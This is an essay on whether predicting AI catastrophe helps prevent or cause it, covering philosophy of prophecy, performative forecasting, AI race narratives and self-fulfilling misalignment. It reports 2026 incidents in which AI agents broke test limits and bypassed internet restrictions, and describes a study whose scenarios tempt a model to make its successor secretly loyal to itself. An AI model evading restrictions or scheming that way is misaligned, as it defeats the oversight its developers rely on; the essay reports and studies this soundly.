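In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This looks like an if-then commitment working as intended. OpenAI had already acted in August, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

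OpenAI looks worse when judged by its earlier policy. Under that policy, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was "high" or below, and had to stop if the risk was "critical". Astra might have passed if its safeguards were good enough, but outsiders can't easily tell, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had kept its promise.

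Anthropic weakened its commitment that February. Its earlier policy had promised a pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Carnegie Endowment had already suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" for when a less careful rival was close behind. But if the leading companies are roughly level and all have such a clause, none of them ever has to stop. The clause also depends on predicting what rivals are about to build, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to predict the worst.

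Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work later in the year. After a serious incident in July, in which its AI agents acted outside the limits of a test, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another of its agents got around a restriction, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

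The companies seem to have paused in response to events and restricted access in response to tests of their own models. None of these steps required anyone to settle on a P(doom), which is good evidence that companies can act without one. However, the pause lasted only two weeks, and a new failure less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run suggests that the first repairs were incomplete.

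It's harder to say how much the forecasts contributed indirectly. Companies wrote policies about catastrophic risk from 2023 because people had been predicting such risks. Without those predictions, their staff might have treated an agent that broke its limits as an ordinary software fault. But any company whose product had caused a serious security incident might suspend work on it, if only on legal advice.

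A company that uses incidents to decide when to stop is also predicting that small, visible failures will come before any large one. The failures of 2026 fit that prediction so far, since people noticed and survived them. But many people who fear superintelligence expect a capable system to behave well until nobody can stop it. If they are right, a quiet year after a run of small incidents would not be reassuring.

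## The case for predicting catastrophe in order to prevent it

If the first clear failure of a superintelligent system could also be the last, people who need an incident to persuade them will act too late. Some philosophers have therefore proposed predicting the catastrophe vividly and publicly in order to prevent it. The trouble with this plan is that a prediction that prevents the catastrophe turns out to be false. The Bible contains an early example, in which God sends Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his prophecy didn't come true.

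The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, explains why predicting a catastrophe in order to prevent it is a puzzle. To be effective, a prophet of doom must announce a future that he knows will not come about, because announcing it will prevent it. His prediction is then false, but if it were true, trying to prevent the catastrophe would seem pointless.

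Ordinary warnings don't raise this puzzle. Dupuy's example is Bison Futé, the French service that tells motorists when to expect traffic jams. Its forecasters describe what would happen if drivers kept to their plans, so that some will change them. A prophet, however, claims to describe the only future there will be. Conditional warnings about AI work like the traffic service, so anyone who thinks we need prophets has to explain what those warnings lack.

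### Fate and the doctor

The argument about Aristotle's sea battle concluded that if statements about the future are already true or false, nobody has anything left to decide. Later Greek philosophers gave it a more practical form, the "idle argument", which Cicero reports in *On Fate*:

1. If it is true that you will recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is true that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
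3. One or the other is true.
4. So calling a doctor is pointless.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that fate settles everything, but he rejected the argument that action is therefore pointless. He answered that fate can settle two events together. If Laius is fated to have a son, nobody would add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover because she calls the doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

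The mistake is in the first two lines. A prediction can be true even though the outcome depends on what people do. "You will recover" doesn't imply "you would recover even without a doctor", and "humanity will survive this century" doesn't imply that it would survive without any work on AI safety, since that work may be why it survives. Likewise, if "AI will destroy humanity" is true, it may be true because companies will ignore warnings they could have heeded.

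This is little comfort to someone who knows that the disaster will happen. She can say that people could have prevented it, but she knows they won't, so she has no reason to spend her last years trying. This difficulty arises for a prophet who claims certainty, but not for a forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 10% or even 90%.

Véliz would reject the idle argument at an earlier step, because she denies that there are any facts about the future. She writes in *Prophecy*, as quoted by Martin Cohen in *The Philosopher*, that "facts belong to the present and the past" and that "there are no facts about what doesn't exist." On this view, Jonah said nothing false in Nineveh, because there was not yet any fact for him to get wrong. Cohen objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. Véliz could reply that the sum isn't about tomorrow and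 that the sunrise is only very probable.

The past doesn't exist either, which is a bigger problem for her argument. There are no dinosaurs now, yet it is a fact that they lived. She could reply that the past has left traces, but then she would be relying on evidence rather than existence, and astronomers have excellent evidence about next year's eclipses. Cohen also reports that she accepts calculable probabilities about some things but treats predictions about people as guesses. The non-existence of the future can't support that distinction, since neither tomorrow's rain nor tomorrow's vote exists.

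She doesn't need the claim. She wants people to stop treating a powerful man's prediction as settled, and Chrysippus gives them a way to do this even if there is a fact about what will happen, because that fact may depend on whether they obey him.

### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, and was unprepared for technologies that could alter the conditions of life everywhere. People's actions can now have effects far beyond what they can foresee. His answer included a "heuristics of fear", which meant using fear to discover what we value. Healthy people seldom think about health until they might lose it, and someone who imagines a world without human beings may likewise learn what she would want to protect. Nobody has lived through such a loss, so imagining it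 takes effort. Jonas thought people had a duty to make that effort and to let it move them to fear for people not yet born, rather than to panic about themselves.

A mere possibility is enough for this exercise, but it isn't enough for policy, because anyone can answer a frightening possibility with a hopeful one. Jonas therefore added a rule that when the stakes are this high, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. He had several reasons:

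- Evolution takes small steps and can afford mistakes, while modern technology takes enormous steps, which have more ways of going wrong than of going right.
- Technical developments gather momentum. People are free to refuse the first step but find each later one harder to refuse, so they should be most careful at the start.
- Humanity already has something precious to lose, including its ability to judge what is good, and a failed attempt at improvement could destroy that ability.
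- People may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody owns humanity's future.

Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes the principle behind the last of these reasons, that no one may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the principle beyond extinction, so it might also forbid risking a world in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost the ability to govern themselves.

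The argument from momentum applies well to AI, since a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres will look for reasons to use them. The argument about the number of ways to go wrong is weaker because, as Alexander's starship example showed, we learn little about how likely each possibility is by counting them.

Jonas allowed people to take extreme risks to escape a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good. A leader could risk the nation to save it from destruction, but not to make it more glorious. By this standard, no company may risk human extinction for the sake of prosperity or longer lives, because humanity can go on without them. But suppose that only advanced AI could stop an engineered plague from killing everyone. Humanity could then die out whether or not the AI was built, so a rule that gives priority to the bad prognosis would no longer settle the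 choice.

Jonas also thought it would be very unjust to mock prophets whose disasters fail to arrive, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit". He was right to write "may", because a disaster also fails to arrive when there was never any danger. Anyone who wants credit for a failed prophecy has to point to something people did because of it and explain how this averted the harm. If 2040 comes without a catastrophe and nobody has changed how they build AI, those who predicted one can't claim that merit.

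### Noah in mourning

Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who studied with Jonas at Marburg, wrote about the atomic bomb and thought people couldn't imagine what they were now able to do. He retold the story of Noah to suggest how a prophet could reach them, and Dupuy quotes his version in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a wife or a beloved child may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah says they have, and when they ask when, he answers, "Tomorrow." He tells them he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today, because after the flood nobody will be left to do it. That evening a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

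The ark won't stop the rain, but the carpenter hopes it will keep Noah's claim that everyone will be dead from coming true. This is a more modest aim than preventing the flood, and perhaps a more realistic one.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy takes from this story the idea that people can know about a danger and still not believe in it, so ignorance is often not the main obstacle to acting. He criticises the precautionary principle for assuming that people fail to act because they aren't sure they know enough. He recalls how Primo Levi tried to explain why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination. Levi cited an old German saying that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist.

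Dupuy's other example is climate change. He notes that scientists could only estimate that warming by the end of the century would be between two and six degrees, but that half of this uncertainty was about what people would do about emissions. He thinks it would be absurd to say that people don't act because they don't know how they will act.

His proposal, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, has roughly four steps:

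1. People who regard a catastrophe as merely one possibility tend not to act, because they assume that they can still avoid it later.
2. They should therefore think of the future as fixed, and of the catastrophe as part of it.
3. From an imagined point after the catastrophe, they should look back at the present and ask what they could have done.
4. This picture of the future must also leave room for the catastrophe not to happen, since otherwise nobody would have any reason to act.

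Dupuy first blames the way people usually picture time, as a branching tree in which they choose which branch to follow. If they prevent a catastrophe, it remains on a branch they didn't take, and it will always be true that it could have happened. He contrasts this with "projected time", in which there is a single future, as fixed as the past, and the past and future determine each other in a loop. He thinks people already understand tragedy in this way. When Oedipus kills a stranger at a crossroads, not knowing that the man is his father, it looks like an accident. Afterwards it looks as though it had to happen, which fits Dupuy's view that an event becomes necessary only by happening.

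Because of this loop, a prophet who wants to be right has to announce a future that people's responses to the announcement will bring about. Mathematicians call such a prediction a fixed point. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if people expect no danger, and that each percentage point of risk the prophet announces makes people careful enough to lower the real risk by three points. If he announces 5%, the real risk is 25%. If he announces 12%, it is 4%. He is right only if he announces 10%, because 40 − (3 × 10) = 10. Dupuy doesn't use probabilities here, but the same condition applies.

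A group can also act as its own prophet. Dupuy's example is French five-year planning, in which people used consultation and research to find an image of the future that they wanted and believed they could achieve. They treated this future as fixed even though they knew that it depended on them. Nobody had to believe in destiny, because the plan was a convention they had adopted.

A catastrophe is harder to fit into the loop than a plan, because people who act on a frightening image prevent it from coming true. In projected time, anything outside the past and the one fixed future is impossible, so a catastrophe that people prevent was never possible, and they had nothing to prevent. Dupuy proposes announcing a future that contains both the catastrophe, as a deterrent, and its absence, to preserve hope. He calls such a future indeterminate. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he distinguishes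 indeterminacy from uncertainty, which concerns only what people know.

Dupuy wants the two parts to be weighted very unequally, with the weight on the catastrophe as small as possible, and vanishingly small for a world nuclear war. It can't be zero, because the war would then not be part of the future and would deter nobody. He compares the result to a court's judgment published with a dissenting opinion, which contradicts the judgment but still belongs to it. The main message of such a prophecy is that people will escape the disaster, but the disaster remains a small part of the predicted future.

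Dupuy's idea differs from a popular version of it. The Philosophical Salon presents it as advice to accept the catastrophe as unavoidable and then act to change destiny itself. Dupuy complains that others have credited him with the claim that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they are certain it will happen. He calls that claim absurd because he thinks it confuses what is certain with what is necessary. Oedipus's crime was necessary once it had happened, but nobody could have been certain of it that morning.

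### Near misses, nuclear and otherwise

Dupuy's main example of a catastrophe that is both present and absent is the nuclear near miss. By his account, the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during the Cold War and afterwards. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that nuclear deterrence hadn't worked and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. He thinks the lesson is to stay neither too close to the abyss nor too far from it.

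He explains the feeling with a story about his daughter, who flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before an Air France plane on the same route disappeared at sea. He was still shaken years later, and wonders whether he would have felt the same if she had flown a month or a year earlier. A near miss affects people because they can picture the disaster, while nobody draws a lesson from the planes that land safely every day.

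McNamara's explanation is simpler, though, and the evidence can't rule it out, because people can only look back on near misses if no nuclear war has destroyed them. Staying close to catastrophe is also dangerous. If each near miss had a 2% chance of ending in war, thirty of them would carry a 45% chance of at least one war. Even if near misses do make people more careful, nobody should want them to keep happening. The AI incidents of 2026 were much less dangerous and still frightened companies into pausing some of their work, but none came close to causing extinction, so they may not have helped anyone imagine it.

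Dupuy's main work on AI is historical. *The Mechanization of the Mind*, according to Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, explains how the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, also laid the foundations of AI. On another Stanford University page, he includes "runaway advanced technologies" in a list of looming disasters, but his examples are synthetic biology and human genome editing. *Living with Uncertainty*, a paper about nanotechnology, draws on his work to report that the mathematician John von Neumann expected the builder of automata would soon be as helpless before his creation as people feel before complex natural phenomena. That prediction is much closer to today's fears. Applying enlightened doomsaying to superintelligence therefore means extending a theory that Dupuy developed mainly for nuclear war and the environment.

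### Paralysis, trickery and rival dooms

Dupuy himself has objected that prophets of doom paralyse people. He was criticising the "collapsologists", a group of French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks such claims make collapse more likely by discouraging people who might have acted. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone who considers war certain helps to cause it, and that anyone who considers peace certain becomes careless and so also helps to cause war.

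Only evidence can show whether warnings have this effect, but the theory also has an internal tension. Dupuy begins by saying that people ignore a catastrophe they think merely possible, yet he ends by giving the catastrophe a vanishingly small weight, which most listeners would hear as "possible, but very unlikely". He can reply that this isn't what he means, because in projected time the catastrophe belongs to the one future people actually have. But a method for motivating the public can't depend on the public learning a new metaphysics of time. It's also not clear that people need one, since they buy fire insurance without thinking of the fire as fixed. Insurance may be a poor comparison, though, because people have seen other houses burn.

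The prophet may also have to deceive people. Dupuy calls the traditional prophet's method a ruse. The prophet pretends to read a future that doesn't depend on his listeners, but he has chosen it by working out how they will react. This works best if they don't notice. The temptation to deceive is strong in the example of the 40% risk. If an honest prophet announces 10%, the risk stays at 10%, but a prophet who exaggerates slightly and announces 13% brings it down to 1%. The lie greatly improves humanity's chances, at least until somebody checks his figures and people stop believing him and the next prophet.

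Jonas came close to accepting this. He considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy, and whether a "noble lie" might be justified. Some critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. His defenders reply that these passages are part of the heuristics of fear, and that he meant to show people what they might face if they didn't change voluntarily. On either reading, Véliz's worry that frightened people will hand power to prophets applies here, because a government that had lied to secure emergency powers over AI would have strong reasons to maintain the lie and keep the powers.

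Dupuy's idea of a group that acts as its own prophet avoids the deception. Legislators could publicly adopt the story "superintelligence escapes our control in 2035" and work backwards to what they should have done in 2027 to prevent it. Nobody would have to believe the story. But this looks very much like ordinary scenario planning, and it no longer requires the claim that the future is fixed.

Even an honest doomsayer has no way to decide which catastrophe to prioritise. Suppose that an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity and AI has a 10% chance. Two programmes cost the same, but one would halve the danger from the pandemic and the other would cut the danger from AI by a tenth. If people treat both catastrophes as fixed, the pandemic programme looks five times better. Once they include the probabilities, the pandemic programme lowers the total risk by about 0.05 percentage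 points and the AI programme by about 1 point, or 20 times as much. Dupuy can't appeal to these numbers, because he holds that nobody can assign probabilities to the indeterminacy he describes. A vivid prophecy may get people to act on a danger they already consider serious, but they need another way to judge which dangers are serious.

### Can people predict their own choices?

The French planners were predicting what their own country would do, as a society does when it forecasts whether it will build superintelligence. Some philosophers think that nobody can rationally predict their own choice while still making it, or in their slogan, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, a diner choosing between red and white wine can't rationally assign any probability, not even 50%, to her ordering red. Other people can, and so can she before she starts to deliberate.

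Wolfgang Spohn gave an early argument for this in 1977. The diner chooses by comparing how much she would like the results of each option. The probability that she will order red plays no part in the comparison, so there is no point in assigning one. Spohn and Isaac Levi also argued from betting, as Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, which questions their arguments. If someone asks the diner to stake $90 on her ordering red, and will pay her $100 if she does, she doesn't need to work out how likely she is to order it. She asks herself whether a $10 profit is worth drinking red for, and if it is, she takes the bet and orders red. So if a probability is a rate at which someone would bet, she doesn't have one for her own choice.

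In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defended the thesis against Rabinowicz, partly by arguing that a rational person who assigns probabilities to her options must be certain that she will choose rationally. She must therefore be certain that she won't take any option that the rules of rational choice would reject. Those options are then no longer possibilities for her, so the rules have no options left to reject.

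In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects all of this. A rational person can doubt that she will choose rationally, and even if she doesn't, she may need time to work out which option is rational. Bets are a poor measure of confidence because they can change what people do. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake in a panic. The diner also has plenty of evidence about herself, including her past orders and perhaps a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. She can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

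Hájek adds that the ban would extend to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't put a probability on going to Iraq, he can't put one on her worrying either.

The same would apply to P(doom). The earlier figure of 54% combines a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence with a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. If Levi is right, a society that is still deciding whether to build it can't rationally assign the 60%, so it can't assign the 54% either. Only an outsider could assign those two figures. The society could still assign the 90%, because that figure doesn't depend on what it decides. If Hájek is right, the society can assign all three.

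Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and a deep puzzle that every decision-maker faces. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, propose a version that they think is valid and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology. Hájek reports Huw Price's earlier suggestion that people who are deliberating may assign probabilities to their own choices, but that these are "muted" and don't guide the decision. Amanda Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the weaker claim that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. One example is someone who reads every prediction about herself and does the opposite.

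Hájek thinks the thesis is especially implausible for groups. While a parliament debates a ban on superintelligence, its researchers can estimate whether the ban will pass without any member having to stop deliberating. Each member can also predict what her 400 colleagues will do, because their actions are mostly not up to her.

Something like Price's muting still seems right for the parliament as a whole. A man trying to stop drinking may know that he usually gives in when he walks into a bar. That is a good reason to avoid bars, but not to conclude that he might as well drink. Likewise, a forecast that companies will break a voluntary promise to pause is a good reason for a government to send inspectors. If the government instead treats the forecast as proof that a pause is impossible, it is using a prediction about its own weakness as an excuse for being weak.

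Sometimes there is no single correct forecast. Suppose each of 100 governments would sign a treaty against superintelligence if it expected at least 60 others to sign. "All of them will sign" would come true if they all believed it, and so would "none of them will". A forecaster who knew every government's preferences still couldn't tell which to announce, because the preferences are the same in both cases. The governments would have to settle the outcome by negotiating.

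## Whether publishing a prediction changes what happens

A forecast of how many governments will sign a treaty could save or sink the treaty, but most forecasts affect events less. Let r(p) be the chance of AI catastrophe once someone has published a forecast p and people believe it. The slope of r is how much, and in which direction, the risk changes as the forecast rises. For rain, the equivalent curve is flat, because announcements don't affect the weather. For AI, r might slope down, because frightened people take precautions, or up, because they lose heart or hurry to build the technology before someone worse does. The claim that predicting doom makes it more likely is a claim that r slopes up, which evidence could support or refute.

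### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

A forecast is self-consistent when p = r(p). This is the fixed point that Dupuy's prophet had to find, and two papers from 1954 asked when one exists. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, were thinking largely of prices. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects*, was thinking of elections, where voters may flock to the candidate who leads the polls or rally to the one who trails. They gave the same answer, which is that a self-consistent forecast exists if r is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single probability the proof is short:

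1. If the forecast is 0%, the real chance can't be lower than the forecast.
2. If the forecast is 100%, the real chance can't be higher than the forecast.
3. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the real chance starts at or above it and ends at or below it.
4. If the real chance never jumps, the two must be equal somewhere along the way.

The proof shows that an accurate public forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react.

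Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. The bank's decisions therefore help produce the data on which it later retrains its model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own use generates. This is a more general form of the self-consistent forecast.

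Suppose the real risk is r = 0.30 − 0.25p, where p is the announced risk. If people believe there is no danger, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Setting p equal to r gives 1.25p = 0.30, so the self-consistent forecast is 24%, and announcing it lowers the risk by six points. If the forecaster could observe the risk after each announcement, she could find this forecast by trial and error. Announcing 30% lowers the risk to 22.5%, announcing 22.5% raises it to 24.4%, and a few more corrections bring her to 24%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model settles down in a similar way if the world doesn't react too strongly to its predictions. If each announced point lowered the real risk by three, as in the earlier example of the prophet, she would overshoot by more each time.

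Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r = 0.10 + 0.5p, where p is the probability people assign to it. If nobody fears a catastrophe, the risk is 10%. If a forecaster publishes a figure of 20% and people believe her, the risk rises to 20%. Her forecast is accurate, but publishing it doubled the danger, so a forecaster's accuracy doesn't show that her warnings did no harm.

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from one that makes the smallest errors once its influence is counted. The difference is a problem for anyone who pays forecasters by results. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. In the harmful example, a forecaster who announces the accurate 20% receives an average penalty of 0.16. If she announces 0%, her average penalty is only 0.10, although she knows that the real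 chance is then 10%. She scores better by lying because the lie makes a catastrophe less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict. In the helpful example, she would score best by exaggerating slightly, to about 28%.

Suppose people act only if the forecast chance of catastrophe is at least 20%, and acting lowers the real chance from 30% to 5%. No single published forecast can be accurate. If a forecaster announces 30%, people act and the chance falls to 5%, but if she announces 5%, they don't act and it stays at 30%. Her most accurate option is to announce just under 20%, which is off by about ten points and leaves the chance at 30%. Announcing exactly 20% is off by fifteen points but lowers the chance to 5%. In a large population the response is usually more gradual, because people have different thresholds for acting, but a decision about AI could depend on one president. The forecaster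 can avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, 30% if nobody acts and 5% if people do, which are correct whatever anyone decides.

These examples compare a forecast with a world in which people think there is no danger. But people who hear no forecast still have beliefs about the danger, often from films, so a forecast of 10% might alarm some of them and calm others. Executives, ministers and voters also react differently, and the overall slope depends on whose reactions matter most.

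### Warnings that recruited builders

The best evidence that predicting an AI catastrophe can make it more likely comes from the founders of AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind has some support, since its founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

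It happened again a few years later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which now competes with it. People who took the danger seriously have therefore helped create at least three leading laboratories. We would expect this if warnings persuade people that the technology will be immensely powerful and that somebody will build it anyway.

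These cases don't show how much the warnings sped up AI. Google already had the money and many of the researchers, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012 for reasons unconnected with Yudkowsky. Without the warnings, people who had never thought about extinction might have built the same systems a few months or several years later. The delay would have reduced the danger, but builders who gave no thought to safety would have increased it, and nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

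Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, is sure the harm was larger. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus cites the writer Casey Mock, who thinks officials then tried to seize the technology, and he blames the warnings in part for the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over the military use of its models. He doesn't measure any of these effects, and companies could also impress officials by showing them the product. His argument partly depends on his view that the warnings were hype. In a 2025 draft that he quotes, he was hard-pressed to name any domain in which language models truly act without human intervention. That looks dated after the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of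 the limits of their tests. But the publicity could have done harm even if the warnings were accurate.

Predicting that a rival country will win the AI race is different from predicting a catastrophe, although the two forecasts often appear in the same speech. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University were early to worry about the effects of predicting a rival's win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. The description can come true even if it starts out false. If American officials believe that China is racing, they hurry, and Chinese officials who see this have a reason to start racing.

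Transformer's article, whose author is working with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a longer paper, gives examples of people who profited from the story. The New Yorker reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors testified about the Chinese threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, and shortly afterwards started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

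China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan from March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that the US and China were already racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that there is a race, and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

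This is good evidence that people used the prediction to get what they wanted, but weaker evidence that they got it because of the prediction. The Pentagon would probably have asked for more money anyway for a technology that was improving so fast. The clearest sign of harm in the article is an anecdote from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that America's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

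Catastrophe warnings may also have helped to produce the race policies. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind the Biden administration's October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. Such limits slow a competitor but also antagonise it, so their net effect on the danger is unclear. Talk of superintelligence doesn't always push governments apart. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and what Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It would have been hard for them to agree to this if nobody had predicted trouble.

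### The reception of AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. In this detailed scenario, AI systems take over AI research while the United States and China race each other. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. Many readers objected that publishing such a story would help make it true. According to a blog post called *Hyperstition*, this objection was so common that an interviewer asked Kokotajlo and Alexander to show why their work wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy.

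The post's title is a word for speaking something into existence. Its example is the author's friend Bruce, who told himself every day that he would buy a historic mansion until he bought it. This took no magic, because he was talking to himself and his family, who could make the purchase happen. The staff of AI companies can likewise help bring about the future they read about, unlike most other readers.

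Saffron Huang, who researches AI's effects on society at Anthropic, made the best-known version of the complaint and expanded on it in a podcast interview, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thinks *AI 2027* advertised its authors' skill as forecasters and told such a smooth story that the outcome seemed nearly inevitable. The authors' hope that it wouldn't happen appeared only in a footnote, and they did little to show readers where they could intervene. In the scenario, humanity's fate depends on whether a small committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found it depressing. Huang would have preferred an account of what drives AI progress and what people could do to change its direction.

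In the interview, she summarised Kokotajlo's online reply to her. He and his colleagues didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so it was better to start a broad public conversation than to persuade a few powerful people in private.

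In his reply about influence, Kokotajlo may have meant that the companies were already racing and had little to learn from him, while the public had a lot to learn. Otherwise the reply is odd, because a warning that influences nobody can't prevent anything. Huang thought he was underrating his reach, and she seems to have been right. Within two months Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States might ever pause, Vance said he didn't know, and worried about what would happen if China didn't pause too. The same reasoning leads to the bad ending in the scenario, though Vance very likely held this view already.

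Some readers also took the scenario to be more certain than it was. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes it as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although the scenario has a second ending. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it "speculative science fiction" and describes its intelligence explosion as continuing inexorably. Both accounts come from hostile critics, who aren't typical readers and weren't moved to build anything. But they suggest that an alternative ending isn't enough to make people treat a vivid story as conditional.

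Huang and her interviewer softened towards *AI 2027* as they talked. The interviewer pointed out that it at least gives readers a sequence of events to argue with, whereas a prediction market gives them only a number. She also suggested a useful test of a forecast: ask what people would naturally do on hearing it. If the typical reader of *AI 2027* writes to Congress, the forecast helps to prevent what it describes. Voters who hear that their candidate is sure to win, however, may stay at home, and she may lose as a result. By this test, a scenario should come with something for the reader to do, and Huang asked why *AI 2027* came out before its recommendations were ready.

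### Text that future models read

A published prediction may also influence AI systems directly, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A model that learns from this text how AIs are expected to behave might behave that way. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", and it would make r slope upward even if every human reader responded sensibly.

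Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four small 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

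The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its own successor and offers it the chance to make the successor secretly loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

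| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
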